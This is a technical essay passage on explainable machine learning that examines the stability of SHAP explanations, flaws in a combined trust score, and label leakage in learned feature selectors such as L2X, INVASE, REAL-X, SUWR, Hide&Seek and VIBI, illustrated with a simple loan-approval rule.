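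Explanations can also disagree between retrained models. Marginal SHAP gave income 0.28 and the guarantor 0.11 under the loan rule, but gave income 0.11 and the guarantor 0.28 under the guarantor rule, which fits the same lender's records. Each explanation is faithful to its own rule, so improving SHAP would not make them agree.

To find out whether a change in an explanation comes from the explainer or the model, we can first rerun the explainer on the same input and model. Any difference between these runs comes from the explainer. We can then switch to the nearby input or retrained model while keeping the same masks and replacement values. If the explainer divides both inputs into the same parts, any remaining difference must come from the model's outputs.

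In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) similarly tested the effect of two random seeds. The first controlled the model's training, and the second controlled which 100 reference records SHAP used. They varied one seed at a time over five runs and compared every pair of runs. Retraining the model generally changed the explanations more on two small datasets, with 392 and 988 records, while resampling the reference records changed them more on two datasets of about 45,000 records. The experiment did not fully separate the two sources of variation, because the second seed did not always control how Kernel SHAP sampled groups of features.

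On one of the large datasets, which records borrowers' credit histories, the most important feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs on the same input and neural network. The ordinary distance between the lists of attributions was still small, because features with nearly equal attributions can swap ranks when those attributions change slightly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's measure uses that kind of distance, so it could miss a change in the top feature, which a reader would notice first.

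### What averaging does to the question

Averaging over runs of one explainer is harmless if the model, the input and the reference distribution stay the same, because it only removes sampling noise. Averaging over inputs or models also makes explanations more stable, but the result describes several inputs or models instead of the original one.

SmoothGrad averages the model's gradients over noisy copies of one input. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad's explanations change by at most M/(2σ) per unit of distance between inputs, where M is the model's steepest slope and σ is the width of the noise. Doubling σ halves this limit, but the explanation then describes a wider region and reflects less of the model's behavior at the input itself.

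The loan example shows the problem with averaging explanations over models. The average SHAP values under the two rules are 0.19 for income, 0.11 for savings and 0.19 for the guarantor. A lender that retrained many times and averaged the values would get a stable explanation in which income and the guarantor count equally, which is not true of either rule. That explanation is correct for a model that averages the two rules' outputs, but no lender is using that model.

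*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2025) fitted 10,000 logistic regressions to real data to distinguish tumours from normal tissue, using 100 strengths of regularization (a penalty on large coefficients) on each of 100 splits of the data. The most and least regularized models differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points but ranked different genes highest. One gene, HMGCS2, was in the top 50 in 73 of the 100 splits when regularization was strong, but in none when it was weak.

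Bensmail then simulated researchers who try a range of strengths, average the explanations and report the top 50 genes. The averaged list typically shared 41 genes with the closest single model, but the closest model varied with where the researcher had centred the range. HMGCS2 was in none of the 50 simulated reports. In 43 of them, the list combined genes from the two kinds of model more fully than any model the researcher had fitted. Each explanation was already an average over 200 patients, so it was less local than an explanation for a single applicant. The result was worse in a second test, which refitted a published method on 20 resamples of its data. The closest refit contained only 23 of the 50 averaged genes, and no gene was in the top 50 of all 20 refits.

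An average over models may still suit a biologist who wants to know which genes tend to be useful for prediction, but not an applicant who wants to know why one particular model's output led to their refusal. An alternative, which Bensmail credits to Laberge and others, is to report only the statements that hold for all the good models. For the two loan rules, almost the only such statement is that savings do not rank above either of the other facts.

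Simplifying the reference data can also make explanations more stable. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the reference records with a few cluster averages, repeated runs agreed much more closely. But for a decision tree on the credit histories, the top three features then differed substantially from those obtained with the full reference data in 89% of comparisons, versus 6% when they used randomly drawn records instead.

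### Reporting fidelity and stability

The checklist from Sarpong and Commey would make such differences easier to trace. They organize the assumptions that researchers should report around five choices:

- The value function defines what it means for a feature to be absent.
- The reference is the input or population used for comparison.
- The path is the route from the reference to the input, for methods that add up gradients along the way.
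- The perturbation distribution determines which altered inputs count as nearby.
- The conservation rule determines what total a method must preserve as it passes credit back through a network.

Two studies that report these choices may turn out to have addressed different questions. If the choices match and the explanations still differ, the difference must come from the models, the inputs or the estimation. The assumptions alone don't show how accurate or repeatable an explanation is, so readers also need measurements of both.

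*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* combines the two measurements into a Trust Score:

T = αR + βF, with α + β = 1.

R measures input stability. The auditor adds noise to the input, compares the explanations before and after as if they were probability distributions, and subtracts the average divergence from 1. For F, the auditor replaces the top k features with their averages and computes

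F = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top k)| / |f(x)|,

then averages over several values of k. The default weights are 1/2 each. The framework's designers tested it on 253 records about malnutrition in Madagascar, with LIME and SHAP as the explainers.

Their results show that similar combined scores can hide differences in stability and fidelity. SHAP on XGBoost scored 0.80 and LIME on a neural network scored 0.81, but SHAP had a stability of 0.98 and a fidelity of 0.62, while LIME had 0.74 and about 0.88. The two are therefore not equivalent for someone who mainly needs repeatable explanations or someone who mainly needs faithful ones.

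F has a more serious problem. The paper interprets a value near 1 as evidence that the top features matter, but the formula gives 1 when removing them changes nothing. If we test only the top feature for our applicant and remove it by setting it to "no", an explanation that names income gets F = 0, because the rule then refuses the application. An explanation that names the irrelevant district gets F = 1. If both are perfectly stable, the correct explanation has a Trust Score of 0.5 and the wrong one has a score of 1.

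The mistake affects the paper's rankings. LIME on XGBoost had the lowest Trust Score, 0.64, compared with 0.81 for LIME on the neural network. If we instead count a larger change in output as better fidelity, the order reverses, with scores of about 0.52 for XGBoost and 0.43 for the neural network.

Adding fidelity and stability together would still be a basic weakness even if the formula were corrected. An explainer that gives every input the same attributions is perfectly stable, so with equal weights it scores at least 0.5 even if its fidelity is zero.

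## L2X and its successors: networks trained to select features

Most of the methods so far score every feature and leave the reader to decide how many matter. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced L2X, which instead shows k features of an input, hides the rest, and tries to choose the k that carry the most information about the black box's output. L2X trains a neural network on many inputs in advance. The trained network then explains a new input in one pass, whereas LIME and Kernel SHAP may need thousands of new queries to the black box for each input.

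The loan rule shows why the selected features should differ between inputs. If an explainer must show the same two facts about every applicant, the best pair is income with either savings or the guarantor, which provides 0.704 of the decision's 0.954 bits. If it can choose a pair for each applicant, two facts always settle the decision. It can show income and savings for our applicant, who has all three, income and the guarantor for somebody who has both but no savings, and the lack of savings and a guarantor for somebody who has only an income. For anyone without an income, that fact alone settles the decision.

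### The objective and its lower bound

L2X trains an explainer to maximize the mutual information I(X_S; Y), where X_S consists of the k features the explainer selects from the input and Y is the black box's output. Chen and colleagues proved that, for each input, the optimal explainer selects the k features that best predict the black box's output.

Nobody can compute this directly for a real model, because it requires the probability of each output given every possible set of k features. L2X therefore trains two networks together. The selector chooses the features, and the predictor estimates the black box's output from them, with zeros in place of the hidden values. If Q is the predictor's estimate and P the true probability, then

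I(X_S; Y) = H(Y) + E[log₂ P(Y | X_S)] ≥ H(Y) + E[log₂ Q(Y | X_S)].

H(Y) is the entropy of the output, which training cannot change, so L2X maximizes the last term. The right-hand side is a variational lower bound on the mutual information. The gap between the two is the average KL divergence between P and Q, so a better predictor narrows it.

Suppose the selector always shows income. A perfect predictor assigns a 75% chance of approval to people with an income and 0% to the rest, and the bound equals the true value of 0.549 bits. With a worse predictor that assigns 50% to people with an income, the bound is 0.454 bits.

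### Gumbel-softmax: training through a choice

Networks learn through small adjustments that follow a gradient. But a feature is either shown or hidden, so a slight adjustment to the selector usually leaves the choice unchanged, and the gradient gives no guidance. L2X replaces the hard choice during training with a soft one, using a technique called Gumbel-softmax:

1. The selector computes a probability pᵢ for each feature.
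2. For each feature, L2X draws a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 and adds the noise Gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ) to ln pᵢ. The noise has a useful property: feature i gets the highest total with probability exactly pᵢ.
3. L2X converts the totals into weights that add up to 1: Cᵢ = exp((ln pᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((ln pⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ). The temperature τ controls how close the weights are to a hard choice.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with fresh noise until it has k sets of weights, then keeps each feature's largest weight. The same feature can win more than once, so fewer than k may stand out.
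5. It multiplies each feature by its weight and gives the result to the predictor. Every step is now smooth, so the gradient reaches both networks.

For example, if the probabilities are 0.5 for income and 0.25 each for savings and the guarantor, and the noise is 0.2, 1.5 and −0.3 respectively, the draw selects savings. At a temperature of 1, the weights are 0.32, 0.58 and 0.10, which is far from selecting a single feature. At 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues used, they are 0.002, 0.998 and almost 0.

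After training, L2X drops the noise and shows the k features that the selector weights most heavily. A trained selector therefore gives the same explanation on every run. Training a new selector may still change the explanation, because the objective doesn't favour savings over the guarantor for our applicant.

### The original results

Chen and colleagues used L2X to explain trained networks as black boxes. They compared it with LIME, Kernel SHAP and three gradient-based methods on four artificial problems whose relevant features were known. L2X ranked those features best on two problems and tied for best on a third. Every method did nearly perfectly on the fourth.

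L2X also explained a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. When the network received only the ten words that L2X chose, with the rest set to zero, it gave its original answer for over 90% of reviews. People who saw the ten words agreed with the network on 84.4% of reviews, slightly more than the 83.3% for people who read the whole review. For a second network, one sentence per review was enough to reproduce about 85% of its answers. On images of the digits 3 and 8, four of 49 patches were enough to reproduce 95.8% of a network's answers.

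These results were strong for 2018, but replacing the unselected features with zeros can make a selection look better or worse than it is. Under the loan rule, an applicant with zeros for all but one fact is always refused, so selecting a single fact can reproduce at most the 5/8 of decisions that are refusals.

### INVASE: as many features as the input needs

L2X selects k features even when fewer would be enough. With k = 2, the explanation for somebody without an income includes an irrelevant second feature. *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) lets the number vary. Its selector gives each feature its own probability of being included and makes a separate random draw for each. The objective subtracts a penalty λ for each feature selected, so a feature is worth including only if it makes the output sufficiently more predictable.

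Suppose λ is 0.3 bits and the predictor knows the true probabilities. For our applicant, income raises the probability of approval from 3/8 to 3/4, a gain of 1 bit, and savings then raise it to 1, a gain of 0.415 bits. Both gains exceed the penalty, so the selector shows both facts. For somebody without an income, it shows only one. These selections match the abductive explanations from the logical approach, but if λ were 0.5 bits, the selector would show only income for our applicant.

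INVASE either selects a feature or leaves it out, even during training, and learns which to select through actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method. The selector samples a set of features, and its reward depends on how well the predictor does with them. A third network, which receives the whole input, provides a baseline that makes the rewards less noisy. Actor-critic training avoids Gumbel-softmax but is slow.

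### Leakage: the answer in the choice of features

As with retraining in ROAR, the choice of features can itself give the answer away. Suppose L2X may show one fact about each applicant and sets the others to 0, which also stands for "no". The selector can use this code:

| Decision | Fact shown | What the predictor receives |
|---|---|---|
| approve | income = 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| refuse | any fact whose value is 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

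Every refused applicant lacks at least one fact, so the code always works. The predictor is always right and gets all 0.954 bits, although income alone makes approval only 75% likely. Surrogate fidelity is perfect, but the explanation is misleading. It suggests that income was enough for approval, and it may give the lack of a guarantor as the reason for refusing somebody who has no income. The lower bound doesn't prevent this, because it includes all the information that the predictor can extract from its input.

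Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that joint training rewards selectors for encoding the prediction in their choice of features. If the input determines the output, there are no more classes than features, and training penalizes each extra feature, the best possible selector shows at most one feature. This works because each class can be given its own mask. Showing at most one of an image's 784 pixels allows 785 different masks, far more than a predictor needs to tell ten digits apart. If the output is uncertain, the selector can use each mask to stand for a different set of probabilities.

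They also proved that joint training can hide a feature that determines which others matter. For the loan rule, a selector could select no features for people without an income, and savings and the guarantor for everybody else. The predictor then predicts refusal when it receives no features, and otherwise predicts approval if either feature is "yes". Its predictions are always right, but income never appears in an explanation.

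Scoring methods can also leak information about the class through the order of their scores. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024) found this in *Saliency Methods are Encoders* when they applied 12 such methods, including Kernel SHAP, to networks trained on small logical problems.

### REAL-X and EVAL-X

Jethani and colleagues' remedy, REAL-X, stops the predictor from learning to infer the answer from which features the selector chose. It trains the predictor on random subsets, including each feature with probability one half, so the choice of features carries no information about the answer. The selector then has to find features whose values help this predictor. EVAL-X tests any selector by measuring how well a predictor trained the same way can recover the answer from the selected features.

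For example, suppose a selector shows the day of the week for approved applicants and nothing for refused ones. Its own predictor can be right every time. Because the day is irrelevant to approval, the EVAL-X predictor gives every applicant a 3/8 chance of approval. It therefore predicts refusal each time, and its accuracy is only 5/8.

The table shows the results on handwritten digits. BASE-X is REAL-X with joint training. Jethani and colleagues included it to check that any improvement came from training the networks separately.

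| Method | Accuracy, own predictor | Accuracy, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X reached 96.0% by showing a single pixel per image. With EVAL-X, those pixels were hardly better than guessing among ten digits.

REAL-X has an advantage in this test because EVAL-X trains its predictor in the same way, so a separate comparison with radiologists is useful. Jethani and colleagues trained all four methods to distinguish chest X-rays of enlarged hearts from normal ones. Two radiologists then ranked the selections for 50 X-rays by whether they showed enough to make the diagnosis. The average ranks were 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. This is good evidence that REAL-X chose medically relevant regions, but not that a network relies on them.

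None of these experiments explained an existing black box. *Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes selectors trained to reproduce a given model's outputs from selectors trained to predict the labels in a dataset. Jethani and colleagues used labels, so their selections show which features go with a diagnosis in the data. Their proofs apply to both cases, because the output in them can also come from a trained model.

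### How to pass EVAL-X without explaining anything

EVAL-X catches codes that use irrelevant features, but a selector can also leak the answer through its choice of which relevant feature to show. The code in the earlier table does this for the loan rule, and it passes EVAL-X. Given only that an applicant has income, the EVAL-X predictor assigns approval a probability of 75%. Given only a lack of savings or only a lack of a guarantor, it assigns refusal a probability of 75%, and given a lack of income, 100%. Its most likely answer is right for all eight applicants, but would be wrong for one if the selector always showed income.

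Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, exploited this weakness on film reviews. For each review, they showed the words most typical of the classifier's predicted label in the training data, without checking which words the classifier had used. EVAL-X recovered the correct label for 83.7% of reviews from ten words and 92.4% from 100 words, compared with the classifier's 92.5% on full reviews. Hsia and colleagues counted a drop of more than 10% as detection, so both selections passed.

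Somebody with access to the EVAL-X predictor can do even better by showing it any single word that produces the desired answer. To work without access, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of the predictor and chose words by majority vote. Explanations chosen this way passed if they had at least 50 words.

Hsia and colleagues also inflated scores on ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. One of its metrics, comprehensiveness, measures how much the classifier's confidence falls when the explanation's words are removed, much like a deletion test. Hsia and colleagues added a detector that recognizes texts with words removed and makes the classifier change its answer. The predictions and explanations for ordinary reviews stayed the same, but LIME's comprehensiveness rose from 0.38 to 0.82. The score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, which is higher than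 LIME's original score.

The ERASER result requires somebody to tamper with the model, so it mainly undermines scores that a model's owner reports. The EVAL-X result needs no tampering. EVAL-X measures whether the chosen words predict the label, which they can do without having influenced the classifier, so a high score is weak evidence of attribution fidelity.

### SUWR: when a selection cannot leak

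Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, gave an exact definition that covers selective evidence as well as codes. A selector has no label leakage if learning that it chose these features, on top of learning their values, never changes the probability of any label:

P(y | x_S) = P(y | x_S, the selector chose S).

A selector has no label leakage if its choice of features adds no information about the label beyond the values of the selected features. It has no feature leakage if the choice also adds no information about the values of the hidden features. Oosterhuis and colleagues proved that a selector meets both requirements if and only if the probability of selecting a set of features depends only on the values of the features in that set.

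REAL-X fails this condition on the loan rule. When limited to one fact, its best selector shows income for seven of the eight applicants and missing savings for the one who has only an income. Missing savings alone make refusal 75% likely, but someone who knows how the selector works can be certain of refusal, because it shows missing savings only for that applicant.

When the selector can show only one fact and the features are independent, the condition prevents it from basing its choice on the applicant. Its best option is to show income for every applicant. The predictor then gets 0.549 bits of information and is right for seven applicants out of eight.

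Oosterhuis and colleagues' method, SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion), meets the condition by revealing features in steps. It picks the first feature without using any values. At each later step it decides whether to stop or reveal more, using only what it has already revealed, and it never hides a feature it has revealed. For the loan rule, it could start with income and stop if the answer is "no". Otherwise it would reveal savings, and it would reveal the guarantor only if there were no savings.

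Meeting this condition can make an explanation longer than it needs to be. An applicant with an income and a guarantor but no savings gets all three facts, although the first two were enough for approval. If the explainer always selected savings when an applicant had them, showing only the first two would count as leakage by this definition, because the selection would reveal that this applicant had no savings. That kind of leakage seems harmless in a loan notice, since the applicant already knows about their savings. The condition is more important when the revealed features are supposed to be the only ones behind a prediction. SUWR is designed for that case. Its own predictor makes the predictions, so it is more a replacement for a black box than an explanation of one.

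To test existing methods for leakage, Oosterhuis and colleagues made a problem with ten yes/no features and calculated the highest accuracy a predictor could reach without leakage for each average number of selected features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and a fourth method, TabNet, all exceeded that limit, so all four leaked, while SUWR stayed within it. On separate artificial data, SUWR also predicted new cases better than the other four. Oosterhuis and colleagues suspect that leakage encourages overfitting, because a code that fits the training data may not work on new inputs.

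### Hide&Seek: random values in place of zeros

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, went back to joint training but changed what the predictor receives. Their selector, Hide, gives each feature a mask m between 0 and 1. The predictor, Seek, receives

z = m × x + (1 − m) × x̂,

where x is the real value and x̂ is a value of the same feature from a random record. A random value is much harder to recognize as a replacement than a zero. The mixture is smooth, so the method needs no random choice of features during training. The penalty on large masks starts near zero and grows with the square of the training time, which lets the networks learn to predict before they have to economize.

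The main test has 11 features, one of which is a switch. Its sign determines which of two formulas, with different features, produces the label. The switch matters for every input, so a perfect selector would always include it. Ellinson and colleagues proved that when zeros replace hidden features, a jointly trained selector and predictor can omit the switch for half of the inputs without losing accuracy, because the predictor learns that a zero means, for example, that the switch is positive. They ran each method 20 times on three such problems.

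| Method | Switch found (median) | Time to train and explain |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | about 58% | 3 seconds |
| INVASE | about 51% | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| REAL-X | 100% | 1 minute 16 seconds |
| Hide&Seek | 100% | 5 seconds |

INVASE's result is close to the 50% that the theorem allows, and almost all the relevant features it missed were the switch. If it had always included the switch, it would have found at least 99.8% of the relevant features. The times cover training on 10,000 examples and explaining another 10,000. INVASE's time is partly due to its settings, since it made 10,000 passes through the training data and Hide&Seek made 500.

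A method that finds the switch may still leak. Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X as free of leakage, but it exceeded Oosterhuis and colleagues' limit. Ellinson and colleagues also argue that Hide&Seek couldn't leak if every mask were 0 or 1 and the replacement values came from the conditional distribution. They treat the selected features as fixed, but the selector chooses them after seeing the input.

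The loan rule gives a counterexample. Its facts are independent, so redrawing each removed fact with even odds is conditional removal. Suppose the selector keeps income for seven applicants and the lack of savings for the one with only an income, and the predictor approves whenever it receives "income = yes". The predictor is wrong only if that last applicant's redrawn income is "yes", so its accuracy is 15/16. Without leakage, one fact allows at most 7/8. Random replacement therefore weakens the leak but does not remove it, whereas replacement with zeros would allow perfect accuracy with the same selector.

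Partial masks can also reveal features that Hide&Seek doesn't count as selected. It counts a feature as selected only if its mask exceeds 0.5, but with a mask of 0.1, a yes/no feature produces a mixture of 0, 0.1, 0.9 or 1, each of which reveals the real value. Continuous values, such as those in the main test, are harder to recover from a mixture.

The selectors in these tests were trained on labels, while LIME and SHAP, which Ellinson and colleagues included for comparison, explained separate models trained on the same data. LIME found only about half of the relevant features on the switch problems, but that may partly reflect what the model it was explaining had learned.

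Hide&Seek was not the best method in every test. Ellinson and colleagues also used the records of 30,000 credit-card customers, whose monthly bills and payments are highly correlated, and generated labels from them with known formulas. The F1 scores below, out of 100, combine the share of relevant features that a method found with the share of its selected features that were relevant.

| How the label depends on the features | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X |
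|---|---|---|---|
| product of two features | 99 | 100 | 86 |
| squares of four features | 67 | 100 | 59 |
| mixed formula with four features | 100 | 99 | 69 |
| switch between product and squares | 74 | 57 | 62 |
| switch between product and mixed formula | 81 | 74 | 66 |
| switch between squares and mixed formula | 71 | 62 | 52 |

INVASE scored best on the squares by a clear margin and on the product by a narrow one. Neither problem has a switch that could be hidden. Hide&Seek scored best on all three switch problems, but its scores were much lower than on independent features.

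Ellinson and colleagues then trained the methods on the customers' real defaults. INVASE and Hide&Seek predicted these with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.770, a difference within the margin of error, while REAL-X scored 0.756. (AUROC is the probability that a method gives a random defaulter a higher risk than a random non-defaulter.) These scores measure only prediction, because nobody knows which features a correct explanation of a real default should select.

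## VIBI: explanations as an information bottleneck

VIBI (variational information bottleneck for interpretation) is closely related to L2X. Both train a predictor together with a selector that shows k features of an input. L2X rewards only accurate prediction. *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach* (Bang, Xie and colleagues, 2019) added a penalty to keep explanations brief as well as informative. The penalty comes from the information bottleneck, a theory of what makes a good summary. Other researchers have used the same theory to build explainers that add noise inside the network.

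### The information bottleneck

Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed the information bottleneck in 1999. Let x be the input, y the output we want to predict, and t a summary of x. The best summary maximizes

I(t; y) − β I(x; t).

The first term increases with the information the summary contains about the output, and the second subtracts β for every bit the summary keeps about the input.

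A summary made from x alone can't hold more information about y than about x. If β is 1 or more, the penalty for information about x is therefore at least as large as the reward for information about y, and no summary does better than an empty one. *On the Information Bottleneck for Stable Variables* (2026) makes this argument with β multiplying the information about y instead, so there no summary does better than an empty one when β is between 0 and 1. Both conventions are common, and a large β has opposite effects in them.

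For the loan rule, x is the applicant's three facts and y is the decision. The last three columns give the value of the objective at three prices:

| Summary | I(t; y) | I(x; t) | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| income | 0.549 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| income and savings | 0.704 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.50 |
| all three facts | 0.954 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.05 | −0.85 |
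| the decision itself | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.38 |

If the summary has to be a fixed set of facts, the best one includes all three when the penalty weight on retained information is low, only income when it is higher, and nothing when it is higher still. But for any model that always gives the same output for the same input, the decision itself scores higher as a summary than any of these at every weight below 1. Repeating the decision doesn't explain it, so an explainer has to restrict what the summary can be. VIBI requires the summary t to consist of features selected from the input, with the rest set to zero.

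That restriction doesn't rule out the last row, because VIBI's selector can leak the answer just as L2X's can. If it selects savings for the applicant who has only an income, and income for everyone else, the predictor receives a 1 for every approved applicant and only zeros for every refused one. The exact bottleneck objective gives this leak the highest possible score.

### From the objective to a loss

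Nobody can calculate these two quantities exactly for images or long texts. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replaced each with a bound that a neural network can optimize. For I(t; y) they used a lower bound of the same kind as L2X's, in which a predictor q estimates the output from the summary. For I(x; t) they chose a fixed distribution r(t), called the prior, and used

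I(x; t) ≤ E[D(p(t|x) ‖ r(t))],

where D is the KL divergence and p(t|x) is the distribution of summaries for the input x. If the summary is the applicant's income and the prior gives "yes" and "no" even odds, the right-hand side is 1 bit, which is exact. With a prior of 90% "yes" it is 1.74 bits, so a poor prior overstates the cost but never understates it.

Alemi and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, with a hidden layer of the classifier as the summary. The error rate was 1.13% at β = 0.001, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network. The error rose sharply once β passed about 0.01, when the summary held less than the 3.3 bits needed to distinguish ten digits.

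In VIBI, a list z of zeros and ones marks the selected features, and t is x multiplied by z, feature by feature. Bang and colleagues train the two networks to maximize

E[log q(y|t)] − β E[D(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))].

The first term rewards prediction, and the second penalizes the selector when its probabilities for this input differ from a fixed prior. Setting β = 0 removes the penalty and gives L2X. As in L2X, Gumbel-softmax makes the selection smooth enough to train. Training needs only the black box's outputs, so anyone who can query the model can use VIBI without access to its internals.

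### What the penalty does

Alemi and colleagues' penalty applies to the summary, whereas VIBI's applies only to the choice of features. To justify the change, Bang and colleagues prove that

I(x; t) ≤ I(x; z) + H(x),

where H(x) is the entropy of the input. They then use the KL penalty as an upper bound on I(x; z). The inequality is true, but it gives no control over I(x; t). For discrete inputs such as words or stored pixel values, a summary can never hold more than H(x) bits about the input, with or without a penalty. An applicant's three facts have an entropy of 3 bits. Training can lower I(x; z) to zero, which leaves a bound of 3 bits, enough to reveal the whole application.

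The slack enters late in the proof. Together, x and z provide exactly H(x) bits of information about x. Bang and colleagues split this into I(x; z) and the entropy that remains in x once z is known, then replace the second part with the larger quantity H(x). For example, if a selector always shows all three facts, I(x; z) is zero because its choice never varies, but its summary contains all 3 bits. A VIBI explanation stays short because of the limit of k features, which L2X also has.

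The penalty does have an effect, though not the advertised one. Its average over inputs is

I(x; z) + D(p(z) ‖ r(z)),

where p(z) is the selector's average choice across all inputs. The first part measures how far the choice depends on the input, and the second how far the average choice departs from the prior.

A selector can leak the answer only if its choice depends on the input, so the first part may limit leakage. The protection is weak at the values of β that Bang and colleagues used, 0.01 and 0.1. Compare an honest selector that always shows income with the leaking one described above. Leaking raises the information about the decision from 0.549 to 0.954 bits, a gain of 0.406, and the leaking selector's choice carries 0.544 bits about the applicant. If the prior matches each selector's average choice, the leaking selector scores better whenever β is below 0.75. If the prior instead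 gives each of the three facts equal odds, the penalty is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits for any selector that chooses with certainty, whether it leaks or not, so the honest one gains no advantage.

The penalty also applies to faithful explanations that need to vary. An applicant with no income and an applicant with only an income were refused for different reasons, but a selector is penalized for showing them different facts.

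Bang and colleagues also argue that the penalty removes repetition. They compare two explanations of a positive film review, "great, great" and "great, thought provoking", each with two items. They say the first has more mutual information with a review full of "great", and therefore a higher penalty. But VIBI's penalty depends only on the probabilities of selecting each position in the text. If the selector gives the second "great" and "thought provoking" the same probability, swapping one for the other doesn't change the penalty.

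The example seems backwards even for the exact objective, because a repeated word normally adds less information about a review than a new one does. Suppose the lender's records include a district that is an exact copy of income. Showing income and district reveals 1 bit about the applicant, while showing income and savings reveals 2, so the penalty on information favours the repetitive pair. The only advantage of showing savings is that they add 0.156 bits about the decision, so at any β above 0.156 the exact objective favours income and district.

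### Two measures of fidelity

Bang and colleagues tested VIBI on a recurrent network that classifies film reviews with 87% accuracy and a convolutional network that reads handwritten digits with 97% accuracy. They measured fidelity in two ways, both by how often the predictor gives the black box's answer. "Approximator fidelity" uses the relaxed masks from training, in which hidden parts keep small non-zero values, and averages 12 random draws. "Rationale fidelity" uses hard masks, which keep the top k parts and set the rest to zero. These are some of the results, in per cent:

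| Parts shown | L2X, relaxed | VIBI, relaxed | L2X, hard | VIBI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review: one sentence | 87.6 | 87.7 | 72.7 | 73.1 |
| Review: five words | 73.8 | 74.4 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| Review: three groups of five words | 83.3 | 83.5 | 69.4 | 66.0 |
| Digit: four 4×4 patches | 95.3 | 94.8 | 65.0 | 77.5 |
| Digit: six 4×4 patches | 95.7 | 95.6 | 51.1 | 70.1 |
| Digit: ten 4×4 patches | 96.5 | 96.7 | 83.5 | 93.3 |

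VIBI and L2X perform almost equally well with relaxed masks. Both do much worse with hard masks, because the predictor can no longer use the faint traces of unselected patches that relaxed masks leave in the input. The hard-mask figures matter more, since a reader sees only the selected patches. VIBI usually scores higher on these, by up to 19 points on the digits, although L2X scores 3.4 points higher when the explanation is three groups of five words.

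It is hard to tell how much of that lead comes from the penalty. Bang and colleagues trained each method three times and reported the best run. Their 95% confidence intervals, of about one percentage point or less, reflect the number of test cases, not the variation between training runs. That variation may be large. L2X's score falls from 65.0% to 51.1% when it is allowed six patches instead of four, even though more patches should make prediction easier.

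Changing β gives a similar picture. These are the hard-mask scores for digits, in per cent:

| Patches shown | β = 0 (L2X) | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| four | 65.0 | 65.5 | 65.0 | 77.5 | 71.7 | 68.2 | 68.1 |
| six | 51.1 | 85.8 | 70.6 | 70.1 | 70.8 | 69.0 | 73.0 |
| twenty | 95.4 | 96.2 | 81.5 | 93.4 | 92.9 | 94.6 | 94.3 |

The scores jump as β changes, whereas they should change smoothly if β controlled a trade-off. The best β for four patches also differs from the best for six. With three groups of five words from a review, every positive β gave a score between 66.0% and 66.2%.

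Even at β = 100, VIBI matches 68% of the network's answers from four patches. A true bottleneck would pass nothing at β = 1 or above, so the predictor could only guess among the ten digits. We should expect VIBI's higher score if the compression comes from k, since VIBI passes k patches to the predictor at every β.

Both measures test surrogate fidelity, since they rely on VIBI's own predictor and not on the black box.

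### Receptors and readers

A third black box predicts whether a T-cell receptor, a protein on an immune cell, will bind to a given protein fragment. Its recall, the share of true bindings it identifies, was 0.79 on the training database and 0.40 on a second one. VIBI often highlighted the same amino acids at the same positions in different receptors that bind the same fragment. Predictions for receptors in the second database were significantly better when the explanation matched that of a receptor in the first. Bang and colleagues conclude that a user can safely accept a positive prediction when its explanation has such a match.

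The test can't support the word "safely". All 9,328 pairs in the second database bind, so any positive prediction about them is correct. Someone using the model to choose receptors needs to know how often a matching explanation accompanies a false positive, and measuring that requires pairs that don't bind.

Bang and colleagues also showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk five words from a film review and asked whether the review was positive, negative or neutral. They used only reviews that the network had classified correctly, 200 for VIBI and 100 for each other method, with five workers per review. Workers shown VIBI's words gave the network's answer 44.7% of the time, compared with 35.6% for L2X, 34.2% for a gradient map and 33.8% for LIME. Random guessing among the three answers would score about 33%.

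These totals count "neutral" as a failure, although the network never gives that answer. The paper's supplement has the full breakdown, from which we can calculate the last row:

| Workers' answers | VIBI | L2X | Gradient map | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same as the network | 44.7% | 35.6% | 34.2% | 33.8% |
| opposite to the network | 33.1% | 18.8% | 23.6% | 17.4% |
| neutral | 22.3% | 45.6% | 42.2% | 48.8% |
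| accuracy when not neutral | 57% | 65% | 59% | 66% |

VIBI's words made workers more willing to choose an answer, but they were then wrong more often than with any other method. LIME tended to pick words such as "the" and "is", which left workers undecided about half the time. When they did decide, they were right about two-thirds of the time. As with anchors and LIME, the better method depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer. For a binary decision, though, 57% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

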